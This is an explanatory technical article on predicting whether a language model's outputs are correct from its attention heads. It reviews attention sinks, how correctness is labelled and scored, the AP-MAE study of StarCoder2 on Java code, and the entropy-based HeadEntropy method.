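# Predicting whether a language model's output is correct from its attention heads

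## Attention heads, correct predictions and how a predictor is scored

Attention-based correctness prediction methods use the activity of a language model's attention heads to estimate whether the model's output is right. Attention heads are the units that determine how much each position in a text draws on each earlier position. A researcher records the heads' activity while the model produces a word or an answer, reduces the record to a list of numbers, and feeds the list to a small classifier that predicts whether the output is right. The classifier learns from examples with known answers, then makes predictions on new cases without access to the correct answers. Some methods use a fixed formula instead of a trained classifier.

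Predicting correctness from attention heads is appealing because language models often give fluent but false answers, expert checking is slow, and the model computes its attention weights anyway. It is hard to say how well the methods work, because studies differ in what they count as a correct answer and in how they score the predictor.

### How a head distributes its weight

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process, so a forty-token answer takes forty predictions in a row.

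Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state, in two steps. Attention heads first mix in information from other positions, then a small network processes each position on its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that information passes between positions only through the heads. The StarCoder2 code models, which Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, have 720 heads in the version with 3 billion parameters and 1,920 in the version with 15 billion.

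From each position's hidden state a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The score between position i and an earlier position j is the match between i's query and j's key, scaled by the vectors' length d:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores for position i into weights that sum to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m)), with m running over all positions up to i

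The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the value vectors, using these weights. In an invented example, the text is "The cat sat", preceded by the usual start-of-text marker, and a head's scores for "sat" are 3, 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 1.0, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 31.2. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the last row of this table.

| Position | start marker | The | cat | sat |
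|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1.00 | | | |
| The | 0.73 | 0.27 | | |
| cat | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | |
| sat | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

This table is an attention pattern. The upper right is empty because a position cannot attend to later ones. The weights depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for "sat" would leave its row unchanged. They show which positions matched best relative to the others, and each row adds up to 1 even when none of them matched well.

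Some heads have a function that people can name. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head puts weight on whatever followed it the first time, which makes the model more likely to predict the same continuation. Other heads don't fit a single label. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring line width. They found that it also connected the pieces of long words and the two halves of years such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776". A link between this head and the model's errors in one kind of text may therefore be absent in another.

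### Why the first token collects so much

The start marker gets most of the attention weight in every row of the invented table, and real models often show the same pattern. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the phenomenon and gave a simple explanation for it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Softmax forces every row of attention weights to sum to 1, so a head with no good match must still put its weight somewhere. Early tokens tend to receive it because nearly every later position can attend to them. The paper's experiment with Llama-2-13B suggests that the meaning of these tokens matters little. On a long book, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts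 text) was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the original four tokens with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink helps the model by limiting how much the positions blend together. One head in Gemma 7B puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and on the start marker otherwise. The start marker's value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state when it attends there. Heavy weight on the first token can therefore mean that a head is idle on this input, which might well be informative about errors. That weight can also be large enough to obscure differences among the smaller ones. Katzy and colleagues had to take logarithms of the weights before their pattern-recognition model could learn anything beyond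 the few largest values.

Some newer designs reduce the attention given to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues cut the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8% by adding a gate to each head's output. Another design gives each head an artificial sink to absorb the spare weight, but in the tests in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) the first token remained the main sink in some heads, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a similar remaining sink in DeepSeek-V4. A classifier that relies on first-token weight in a Llama model would probably get much less information from that weight in a gated model.

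### Three things "correct" can mean

Katzy and colleagues predict whether the next token is correct. They hide a piece of a Java file, let the model fill it in and compare its token with the one in the file. This comparison is easy and unambiguous, but it can label a token "incorrect" even when the model's program is valid, because where a line of Java ends is partly a matter of taste.

In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) predict whether a model's final answer is correct. Token-level and answer-level success can each occur without the other, because a series of individually plausible tokens can end in a wrong answer, and a right answer can use none of the reference's wording.

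Other studies test whether the supplied text supports the answer. *Lookback Lens* (2024) and *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) look for contextual hallucination, which is generated text that the source doesn't support. The definitions in *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) separate support from truth. For example, if a brochure misprints the opening year of the Eiffel Tower as 1899 and a user asks the model about the brochure, the answer "1899" is supported even though it is false, and the true answer, "1889", is a contextual hallucination.

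A good result on one of these targets is weak evidence about the others. The share of attention that goes to the supplied text is a natural measure when the target is whether that text supports the answer, but it has no obvious counterpart for a trivia question asked without a document. When the target is a whole answer, each new token also adds a row to every attention pattern, so the researcher must choose which rows to average. That choice can matter less when the target is a single token. Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark, and regard two scores as directly comparable only if the labels, units, metrics and test cases are sufficiently alike.

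### Who decides the label

Once the target is fixed, each output still has to be labelled 1 or 0. A single token counts as correct if it matches the original file. For answers, Ostmeier and colleagues use exact match on trivia, multi-hop questions and mathematics, and a match of the chosen option or label on multiple-choice questions and claim checking. Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it contains more than the reference. F1 is less strict. It combines precision P (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer) as 2PR / (P + R).

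If the reference is "1889" and the answer is "The tower opened in 1889", exact match gives 0. One of the answer's five words is in the reference, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. ROUGE-L, a related measure that also takes word order into account, gives the same 0.33 here. Whether the answer counts as correct depends on the cut-off. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) found cut-offs of both 0.3 and 0.5 in the published work it reviewed, so this answer would be marked correct in one study and incorrect in another, although any human reader would accept it.

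Human judgement is the usual standard, though people disagree too. One annotator labelled 900 answers for Valjakka and colleagues, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.808 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic rules agreed with the human labels substantially less well, partly because a rule that compares an answer with a short reference tends to mark it down for true additions. Language models acting as judges can make the same mistake. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the judges were prompted to assess factual correctness instead of support from the reference.

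The rule used to label answers as correct can change how well a method appears to work. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labelling rules directly using AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector using the perplexity of Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches scored 0.852 with labels from ROUGE-L, but 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini on the same answers. For Llama on trivia questions, the same change of labels raised the perplexity score from 0.733 to 0.789, so lowering all the older scores by a fixed amount would not correct them. *DRIFT* (2026) avoids string matching as unreliable and takes its labels from GPT-4o, which costs more and makes the results depend on another model's judgement.

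### Two common classifiers

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ)))

Ostmeier and colleagues give their predictor one feature per head, derived from attention entropy, a measure of how widely the head spreads its attention weight. They also penalize large coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. A reader can inspect the remaining coefficients. A negative one means that a higher value of that head's feature lowers the predicted probability that the answer is correct.

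A decision tree runs each case through a series of simple tests, such as whether head 12 produced a striped pattern, and ends in a prediction. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new one to the errors of those before it and adds up their outputs. Katzy and colleagues use the boosting program CatBoost because it handles categories directly, and their features are categories (which type of pattern each head produced). Trees can capture combinations of features that plain logistic regression misses, such as a pattern that indicates a likely error only when another head is idle. Boosted trees have no list of coefficients that would explain the result, so Katzy and colleagues use SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction among its features.

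With hundreds or thousands of features, either classifier can latch on to accidents in its training examples. Only its performance on other examples counts.

### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Suppose a correctness classifier scores eight answers, four of them correct.

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.85 | yes |
| C | 0.75 | yes |
| D | 0.65 | no |
| E | 0.45 | no |
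| F | 0.35 | yes |
| G | 0.25 | no |
| H | 0.15 | no |

Calculating accuracy requires a threshold. If every score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "correct", the classifier is wrong on D and F and gets six of eight right, so its accuracy is 75%.

AUROC needs no threshold. In 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher score. The exceptions are F against D and F against E. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875.

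Calibration error measures whether the scores can pass for probabilities. Answers A to D have an average score of 0.80, and 75% of them are correct. Answers E to H average 0.30, and 25% are correct. Each group is off by 0.05, so the calibration error, the average gap weighted by group size, is 0.05. (Real tests use more groups and far more cases.)

Halving every score keeps the order the same, so AUROC is still 0.875. But all eight scores are now below 0.5, so the classifier predicts that every answer is wrong, and its accuracy drops to 50%. The average score is 0.275 while half the answers are correct, which gives a calibration error of 0.225. A method with a good AUROC can therefore be useful for ranking answers for review even if its scores don't indicate how likely a particular answer is to be right. AUROC also works for fixed formulas whose outputs aren't meant as probabilities.

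Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the language model is right. For example, a classifier that correctly identifies 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones has 70% accuracy however often the model is right, and its AUROC need not change either. On a test of 1,000 answers, half of them right, always guessing "correct" would get 50%. The classifier flags 500 answers as wrong, and 350 of them are. On a test of the same size where the model is right 90% of the time, always guessing "correct" would get 90%. The classifier then flags 340 answers, but only 70 of them are wrong, so about four out of five flags are mistaken.

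Studies handle class imbalance differently. Katzy and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each task, half from correct predictions and half from incorrect ones, so the baseline for their reported accuracies of 55% to 70% is 50%. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) also balances its data, to offset differing error rates between datasets. Ostmeier and colleagues report AUROC, which is suitable because their models' own accuracy ranges from 29% to 69% on the three datasets they train on. When a model is 29% accurate, a classifier that always answers "wrong" would be 71% accurate.

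Beating an AUROC of 0.5 can also be easy. HaluBench is a collection of answers labeled by whether the accompanying documents support them. Before Volodichev and colleagues filtered it, a classifier that used word frequencies in the answers, but neither the documents nor attention weights, reached 0.84.

### Access to the model's internals

All of these methods need access to a model's internals, so they can't be applied directly to a commercial system that returns only text. Volodichev and colleagues get around this by running a second, open model on the document and the finished answer, and taking the attention statistics from that model. This works for checking whether a document supports an answer, but it doesn't show the attention inside the model that wrote the answer.

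Even with open weights, attention patterns are not automatically available. FlashAttention, a standard way of speeding up transformers, computes attention weights in small blocks and never stores the full table, which would take about a gigabyte for a single layer with 32 heads at 4,000 tokens. Volodichev and colleagues instead compute summary statistics alongside or just after the FlashAttention pass. For Qwen3-8B, computing the statistics used by five published detectors added 16% to processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

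## Predicting single next tokens in Java code from learned attention patterns

Katzy and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested next-token correctness directly in a study of Java code (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, February 2026). Their classifiers were 55% to 70% accurate, depending on the kind of token the StarCoder2 models had to predict.

The group wanted both to catch errors and to quickly find heads that deserve closer study. Researchers can already trace circuits, the sets of model components that together produce a particular output, but this takes a lot of computing and usually depends on prompts written for the purpose. A method that needs less computing and works on ordinary files could help them decide where to look first. This second aim explains some choices that would be odd in a pure error detector, such as reducing each attention pattern to one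 of a few recognizable types.

### The files and the models

The group chose Java because a parser can find many similar gaps in it. Their parser, tree-sitter, breaks source code into its grammatical parts, so it can locate every string or closing bracket in a collection of files. Nobody has to write the test cases, and the code around each gap keeps the irrelevant material found in real files.

Testing a model on a file from its training data can be misleading, because the model may reproduce the file from memory. Unlike most developers, BigCode, the open collaboration behind StarCoder2, discloses its training data. Katzy and colleagues therefore tested StarCoder2 on files from The Heap, a dataset that several of them had built earlier and stripped of overlaps with StarCoder2's training data.

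The study used all three sizes of the model and no other model family. The 3-billion-parameter version has 720 attention heads (30 layers of 24), the 7-billion version has 1,152 (32 layers of 36), and the 15-billion version has 1,920 (40 layers of 48).

The models fill a gap using the code on both sides of it. An attention head can only draw on earlier positions, so the software puts the code that follows the gap before the point of prediction, and special tokens mark where each part belongs. StarCoder2 learned this format during training. Every input in the study is 256 tokens long, so every attention pattern is a 256-by-256 table.

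### Eleven tasks

This invented fragment contains a gap of every kind that the group tested:

```java
boolean member = true;
double total = price * 1.2;
if (member && total > 100) {
    total -= 5;
    log("discount");
}
return total;
```

| Task | What the researchers would hide here |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `total` in the last line |
| Boolean literal | `true` |
| String literal | `"discount"` |
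| Numeric literal | `1.2` |
| Boolean operator | `&&` |
| Mathematical operator | `*` |
| Assignment operator | `-=` |
| Closing bracket | `)` after `"discount"` |
| End of line | the line break after `total -= 5;` |
| Random masking | any run of 3 to 10 tokens |

In an eleventh task, the model received tokens drawn at random from its whole vocabulary. This noise has no correct continuation, so the group used it only to see what attention patterns look like when the input makes no sense.

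Earlier work on circuits guided the choice of tasks. A model can often fill in an identifier by copying a name from the surrounding code, and attention heads are known to copy from elsewhere in a text. A literal is a value written directly into the program, such as a number or a piece of text. It often appears nowhere else in the file, so the model has to infer it. Some studies place factual knowledge in the small networks between the attention steps, so attention patterns might be less informative about literals.

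The correctness label covers only the next token, so a prediction counts as correct even if the model gets the first token of a long string right and the rest wrong. Tokens within a long variable name can also differ in difficulty. To predict the first token, the model must choose among all the names that could go there, while the later tokens may be nearly automatic. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may miss such differences.

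The group drew the balanced sample of 10,000 predictions per task separately for each model. Each sample depends on which predictions that model got right or wrong, so the test cases may differ across the three model sizes. A small difference in classifier accuracy between the 3B and 15B models is therefore hard to interpret.

### Learning to redraw an attention pattern

One attention pattern in this study contains 32,896 weights, not counting the empty upper triangle, and the largest model produces 1,920 patterns per prediction. A classifier can't learn much from 63 million raw numbers with only 10,000 examples. The group therefore treated the patterns as greyscale images, to summarize each one in a way that reflected its overall shape.

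The researchers first took the natural logarithm of every attention weight. Suppose three weights in a row are 0.6, 0.01 and 0.001. The gap between the first two is 0.59 and the gap between the last two is 0.009, so an image of the weights would show one bright spot on black. Their logarithms are about −0.5, −4.6 and −6.9, with gaps of 4.1 and 2.3, so the smaller weights become visible. The logarithm doesn't change which weights are larger.

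A masked autoencoder learns from these images. It is trained to predict hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones, as Gosthipaty and Paul (2021) describe for ordinary images in *Masked image modeling with Autoencoders*. Katzy and colleagues call their version for attention patterns AP-MAE.

1. The software cuts the 256 × 256 table into squares of 32 × 32. That gives 64 squares, of which 28 lie entirely in the empty upper triangle. The software drops those and keeps 36.
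2. It hides half of the remaining squares.
3. A network called the encoder turns the visible squares into vectors.
4. A smaller network, the decoder, uses those vectors to draw the hidden squares.
5. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the drawing and the original.

To continue a vertical stripe through a hidden square, the encoder has to represent the stripe. With enough training, which uses no information about correctness, its vectors should therefore describe the shapes that commonly occur in attention patterns.

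The group tested whether the logarithm was necessary by training an identical autoencoder on unscaled patterns. In their example, that version produced corrupted squares, while the version with logarithms recovered the main shapes. The corrupted drawing had the lower error, at 0.0005 against 0.0033, but the group cautions against comparing the two numbers because they are on different scales. Nearly all unscaled weights are close to zero, so a network can get a very low error by drawing an almost black square.

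The group trained a separate autoencoder for each size of StarCoder2, on 72 million attention patterns. These came from random gaps of 3 to 10 tokens, as the Hugging Face page for the largest version, *AP-MAE-SC2-15B*, also describes. They kept patterns from only a quarter of the heads in every layer for each prediction so that they could include more distinct pieces of code. Training took less than 100 GPU hours. The encoder has 101 million parameters and the decoder has 25 million.

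All 72 million patterns came from correct predictions, because the researchers feared that unusual patterns might keep the training from converging and didn't know whether wrong predictions produce them. If errors do come with patterns that rarely accompany correct predictions, the encoder was trained on few examples of them and may place their encodings near those of more familiar patterns. Training only on correct predictions also suggests a simpler detector, which would flag a prediction as possibly wrong when the autoencoder reconstructs its attention pattern badly. The paper mentions this kind of anomaly detection as future work but doesn't test it.

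### Sorting the patterns into types

After training, the group ran complete samples through the encoder and took one 512-number summary vector for each head's pattern. To group similar vectors, they used the program UMAP to compress each one to 8 numbers while keeping neighbours close together as far as possible, then used the program HDBSCAN to find dense clusters in the results.

They did this separately for each head because the 15B model had 211.2 million vectors, too many to cluster together, but only about 110,000 per head (10,000 from each of the eleven tasks). A cluster number therefore has meaning only within its own head. For example, cluster 3 might contain patterns with a strong diagonal in one head and patterns with vertical stripes in the next.

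Some of the clusters match shapes that earlier researchers had described. One has a bright diagonal with weaker bands beside it, similar to the pattern of an induction head. Others have vertical lines, which appear when many positions attend to the same token. The group also found nested squares that, as far as they know, nobody had documented. The squares were absent from the noise examples they inspected, so the group suggests that squares may indicate that a head is doing meaningful work, but they did not test this.

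The number of clusters per head also varied with model size. Most heads in the 3B model had only a few clusters, while many in the 7B model had far more, especially in the later layers. The 15B model had fewer heads with many clusters than the 7B model did.

Clustering makes the data manageable but discards much of the detail. Katzy and colleagues show five patterns from one cluster in which the diagonal lines differ in position and strength. They consider this an advantage because the same kind of behaviour can be identified when the tokens come in a different order. For predicting errors, it could be a serious drawback. For example, a head that locates the variable to copy might put its weight on `price` instead of `total`. The line in its attention pattern would shift by a few columns, but the pattern may well stay in the same cluster, making the feature identical for the right and wrong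 predictions.

The clusters also have to cover all eleven tasks, including noise. A head's 110,000 patterns may differ most between tasks, or between real code and random tokens. If nearly all of a head's end-of-line samples fall in one cluster, the cluster number can't help separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

There is another reason to suspect that the summaries lose useful information. According to the documentation for Lightly, a software package for training vision models, masked autoencoders tend to do comparatively poorly when a simple method is applied directly to the output of an encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task. Clustering the AP-MAE vectors uses the encoder in this way. Training it further on correct and incorrect predictions might give better results, but the study doesn't try this.

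### How well the classifiers did

Each sample now consists of one cluster number per head, plus the correctness label. For example, a sample might have head 1 in cluster 4, head 2 in cluster 0, and so on up to head 720, with the label "incorrect". Katzy and colleagues trained a separate CatBoost classifier for each task and model.

They tested the classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into ten parts, training on some of them, testing on a part left out, and repeating this until every part has served as the test. The paper describes its split as "90, 10, 10", which adds up to 110, so the exact proportions are unclear. Results varied little between rounds.

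| Task | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identifiers, boolean literals, string literals | 55% to 60% |
| Random masking | 55% to 60% |
| End of line, 15B model | just over 70% |
| Chance | 50% |

The other five tasks fall within the overall range of 55% to 70%. String literals were the hardest.

Even the low scores are very unlikely to be luck. If each of the 10,000 samples serves as a test case once, chance moves the accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction. A score of 55% is well outside that range, so attention patterns contain some information about whether the next token will match the file.

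But the amount is small. If the language model is right 90% of the time, and a classifier correctly identifies 57% of the wrong tokens and 57% of the right ones, about 13% of the tokens it flags as wrong are actually wrong, compared with 10% of all tokens. A programmer who checked only the flagged tokens would do only slightly better than one who checked tokens at random.

Random masking mixes gaps of all kinds. The group instead selected identifiers and literals because they expected the model to handle each kind consistently, which should have made failures easier to recognize. But the first two rows of the table are similar, so the consistency brought no visible benefit for these three tasks.

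Katzy and colleagues conclude that the language model's accuracy on a task didn't predict how well the classifier would do. They base this on a chart of ten tasks and three models and don't give a correlation coefficient. They also looked into a drop in performance on boolean operators and closing brackets and attribute it to the language models, but leave the reason to future work.

### Why line endings look easier

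The study's best result is a score of just over 70% on line endings, but line breaks in Java are mostly a matter of style. The compiler accepts `name.trim().toLowerCase();` with or without a break after `trim()`. If the file has the break and the model instead predicts the full stop before `toLowerCase`, the prediction is labelled "incorrect". The classifier predicts whether the model will match a particular file's formatting, so the score isn't evidence that attention patterns reveal bugs.

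The sample selection raises a larger problem. In the end-of-line task, as the paper describes it, the hidden token is always a line ending, so a prediction is correct if the model ends the line and incorrect otherwise. A classifier can therefore succeed by detecting that the model is about to end the line, without any information about whether it should. Checking the predicted token would separate correct from incorrect predictions almost perfectly in this sample, but would not work in ordinary programming, where nobody knows in advance that the line should end.

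The sample also leaves out cases where the model ends a line too early, because the end-of-line task only includes places where the line in the file does end. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how often the model is right when it proposes a line break, which is what a programmer who sees one wants to know.

Other tasks have a milder form of the same problem. When the missing token is a boolean literal, a prediction of `true` or `false` may be right or wrong, but a variable name is certainly wrong by the rules of the task. A user also has to know what kind of token belongs in the gap to choose among the specialized classifiers. Java's grammar sometimes narrows this down, but it often allows a variable, a number or a string.

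Katzy and colleagues say that their method works without access to the correct answer. Each classifier's features are computed without it, but the choice of classifier uses some knowledge of the answer in every task except random masking. The random-masking result of 55% to 60% is therefore the most relevant figure in the study for a tool that checks whatever token comes next.

### What the attention patterns might be measuring

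An obvious baseline for the attention method is to classify a prediction as correct whenever StarCoder2's probability for the chosen token is above some cut-off. StarCoder2 already computes these probabilities, so the baseline needs no autoencoder or clusters. The paper doesn't report this baseline, so its results can't show whether attention patterns add any information beyond the probabilities. On line endings, the attention classifier would be a real improvement if the baseline reached 55%, but of little use as a detector if the baseline reached 75%.

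A second missing comparison is with a classifier that receives only the code. Some code is hard for any model to complete, for example because the naming is inconsistent or the relevant definition lies outside the 256 tokens. Attention patterns change with the input, so a classifier trained on them might learn to recognize the sorts of code on which StarCoder2 often fails, without detecting anything about the particular failure. The word-frequency classifier on HaluBench shows how well such surface features can predict errors.

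The layout of the images makes this explanation more plausible. StarCoder2 computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last of the 256 positions. In each head, the weights for that position are all in the last row of the table, which holds 256 of the 32,896 weights, or 0.8%. The other rows show how earlier positions attended to one another, and they affect the prediction only indirectly, through later layers. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct the entire image puts little special emphasis on the last row, so the clusters probably reflect how the model processed the surrounding code more than how it chose the missing token.

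The study doesn't compare its image approach with simpler summaries such as attention entropy, or with a classifier given only the last row of each head. The last-row test would be a natural follow-up, since higher accuracy would mean that the image approach had hidden part of the signal, and lower accuracy would mean that the wider pattern matters. The study names some ways of recognizing image patterns that need less computation, including convolutional networks, but leaves them out with the stated aim of exploring the variety of patterns first.

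SHAP gives a partial view of what the classifiers use, highlighting a small number of heads that differ between tasks. The group then switched off highlighted heads and reports accuracy gains of up to 13.6%. Neither result makes up for the missing baselines, because a head can be important to a classifier even if the classifier is only recognizing difficult code.

### Possible leaks between training and testing

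Cross-validation is a fair test only if the held-out samples played no part in building the classifier. Here they appear to have played a small part. For the 3B model, the paper reports clustering 79.2 million vectors, which is exactly 720 heads times 110,000 samples, so the group seems to have clustered all the samples before dividing them into ten parts.

The effect is probably slight. The clustering programs don't receive the correctness labels, so they can't leak answers, and one tenth of a task's data is 1,000 samples, less than 1% of the patterns that determine a head's clusters. However, a real tool would have to assign each new pattern to an existing cluster, and because of the order of the steps, the reported accuracies don't include any errors from this assignment.

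Having similar code in both the training and test parts could matter more. A Java file can supply many gaps, and files from one project share names and formatting habits. If a project's samples fall in both parts, a classifier can score higher on the test part by learning that project's peculiarities. This would especially affect line endings, because that task measures formatting habits. The paper doesn't state whether the split kept files or projects together.

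Both points would be easy to check. Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, lists the study's code as a public repository with separate folders for the dataset, the autoencoder and the clustering. Another group could fit the clusters on the training data alone, keep each project entirely in either the training or the test data, and add the probability baseline.

### Transfer between model sizes

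An attention pattern for 256 tokens has the same dimensions in every model, so an autoencoder trained on one model's patterns can process another's without conversion. Hidden states, by contrast, may differ between models in length and in what their numbers represent. Katzy and colleagues tested all combinations of the three StarCoder2 sizes. The table gives the average reconstruction error in thousandths (lower is better).

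| Models that supplied the training and test patterns | Average error (× 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 3B for both | 7.07 |
| 7B for both | 7.17 |
| 15B for both | 7.59 |
| 3B and 7B, in the two directions | 7.55 and 7.78 |
| 3B and 15B, in the two directions | 9.53 and 9.57 |
| 7B and 15B, in the two directions | 9.29 and 10.05 |

Between the 3B and 7B models, the error rises by 5% to 10%. For pairs that include the 15B model, it rises by 22% to 40%, depending on the pair and on which same-model score is the reference. The paper calls the loss in quality minimal and notes that the averages are often within one standard deviation of each other. The standard deviations are large, from about 2 to 4 on the table's scale, and presumably reflect how much the error varies from one pattern to another. With a large test set, averages well within that spread of each other can still differ reliably. "Moderate"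 would be fairer for the pairs that include the 15B model.

This test covers only how well the autoencoder redraws images. The correctness classifiers don't transfer with it, because their features are cluster numbers for particular heads. Head 500 of the 3B model has no counterpart in the 15B model, and clusters found for one head don't apply to another. A new model would need new samples, clusters and classifiers, even if the autoencoder could stay the same. The study tests each classifier only on its own model and task.

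All three models also come from the same family. A model with gated attention puts much less weight on the first token, so its images would look different overall. Whether AP-MAE could redraw them is unknown.

### Length, language and cost

The fixed length of 256 tokens holds only a few dozen lines of code. Programmers now give language models entire files or several files at once, and the number of attention weights grows with the square of the length. At 8,192 tokens, 32 times the length, each head's table is 1,024 times as large. AP-MAE can't take a table that large without shrinking it or cutting it up, and either step could change the shapes it recognizes. The authors mention the fixed length as a limitation and propose studying how patterns develop as the input grows.

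They also restrict their conclusions to Java. The method for collecting tasks depends on a parser that can identify each token exactly. English sentences often allow several grammatical readings, so an English parser would sometimes put a gap in the wrong category, and nobody knows how much such mistakes would distort the clusters. Other programming languages would be an easier next step. Python could answer a question about the best result, because a line break in Python usually ends a statement, so a misplaced one is more often a true error than a matter of taste.

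The method also takes a lot of computation. To check one prediction by the 15B model, the encoder has to process 1,920 images of 36 squares each. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of positions processed gives a rough estimate of the computation. By this estimate, encoding the images takes nearly twice as much computation as running StarCoder2 on the 256 tokens, and more than three times as much for the 3B model. The gap is far larger during normal text generation, because the language model can reuse its earlier work and process only one new position for each token, while the images would need encoding again. The authors acknowledge that the architecture is computationally heavy and suggest lighter ones where speed matters. A researcher studying which heads deserve attention has to do this computation only once, but a tool that checks tokens as a programmer types would have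 to repeat it for every token.

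## Predicting whole answers from how widely attention spreads

Katzy and colleagues treat each attention pattern as a picture and summarize it with an autoencoder. Summarizing a head by a single number for how widely it spreads its attention takes less computation. Ostmeier and colleagues use one such number per head in HeadEntropy, a method for predicting whether a model's whole answer is correct. They released it in February 2026 and later revised and retitled the paper. On new questions from the datasets it was trained on, HeadEntropy has an average AUROC of 0.867, practically the same as a classifier that uses hidden states.

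The group also proposes a reason for the link between spread and correctness. In their example, a parent asks whether a child who weighs 24 kg can take a 500 mg aspirin tablet for a fever, and the model recommends half a tablet. The dose fits the weight, but doctors avoid aspirin for feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. The group suggests that the model practiced calculating doses from weights many times in training, so the heads involved focus sharply, while the attention that should connect the weight to the warning about children is still diffuse. The example only illustrates the idea, but parts of the argument can be checked with mathematics and experiments.

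### Two measures of spread

Attention entropy has several definitions. For a row of weights p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1, the two that matter here are

Shannon entropy: H₁ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

2-Rényi entropy: H₂ = −log Σ pᵢ²

Both are 0 when one position has all the weight and log n when n positions share it equally. They can differ when positions share the weight unequally.

| Weights in the row | H₁ | H₂ |
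|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.75, and 0.01 at each of 25 other positions | 1.37 | 0.57 |

Squaring makes small weights almost vanish, so H₂ mostly reflects the largest ones. Shannon entropy, H₁, is more sensitive to a long tail of small weights. This is why the last row of the table has a wider spread than the row above it by H₁ but a narrower one by H₂.

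The first version of the HeadEntropy paper calls Shannon entropy an effective substitute because the two measures rose together in random examples with 8 to 24 positions. But a head that puts most of its weight on the start marker and a little on everything else looks like the final row. A thousand-token prompt can have a much longer tail of small weights, so the choice of measure could matter more there.

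### How easily the weights move

Ostmeier and colleagues chose H₂ because it is tied to how strongly a head's weights respond when its scores change. Differentiating the softmax formula shows what a small change in one score does. A weight responds to its own score at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and to the score of another position j at the rate −pᵢpⱼ, since any weight that j gains has to come from the others. A table of all these rates is the softmax Jacobian:

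J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is a table with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ is the table of all products pᵢpⱼ. The trace of J is the sum of its diagonal, which adds up each weight's response to its own score:

trace(J) = Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ²) = 1 − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − exp(−H₂)

For the weights 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the squares add up to 0.73, so the trace is 0.27. For four equal weights, the squares add up to 0.25, so the trace is 0.75. The same change in a score changes the weights more in a diffuse head. Raising the first score by 0.1 would increase the first weight by about 0.013 with the focused weights and 0.019 with the even ones.

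This identity is exact. The first version of the paper wrongly equated H₂ with a norm of the Jacobian, and the revision replaced the norm with the trace. The revision also uses the trace as the classifier's feature, where the first version used the entropy. For a single row, the trace and the entropy always give the same ranking, but the trace can't exceed 1. When equal weights cover 1,000 positions instead of 100, H₂ rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the trace rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. The trace therefore differs little between heads that are all very diffuse.

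### From settled attention to correct answers

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to make the next token in its training text more probable. Ostmeier and colleagues suppose that the heads that carry a well-learned association eventually stabilize during training, so that further updates would hardly change their attention. A large trace would then indicate a head that training would still change. An answer that depends on many such heads would have less support in the training data and be more likely to be wrong.

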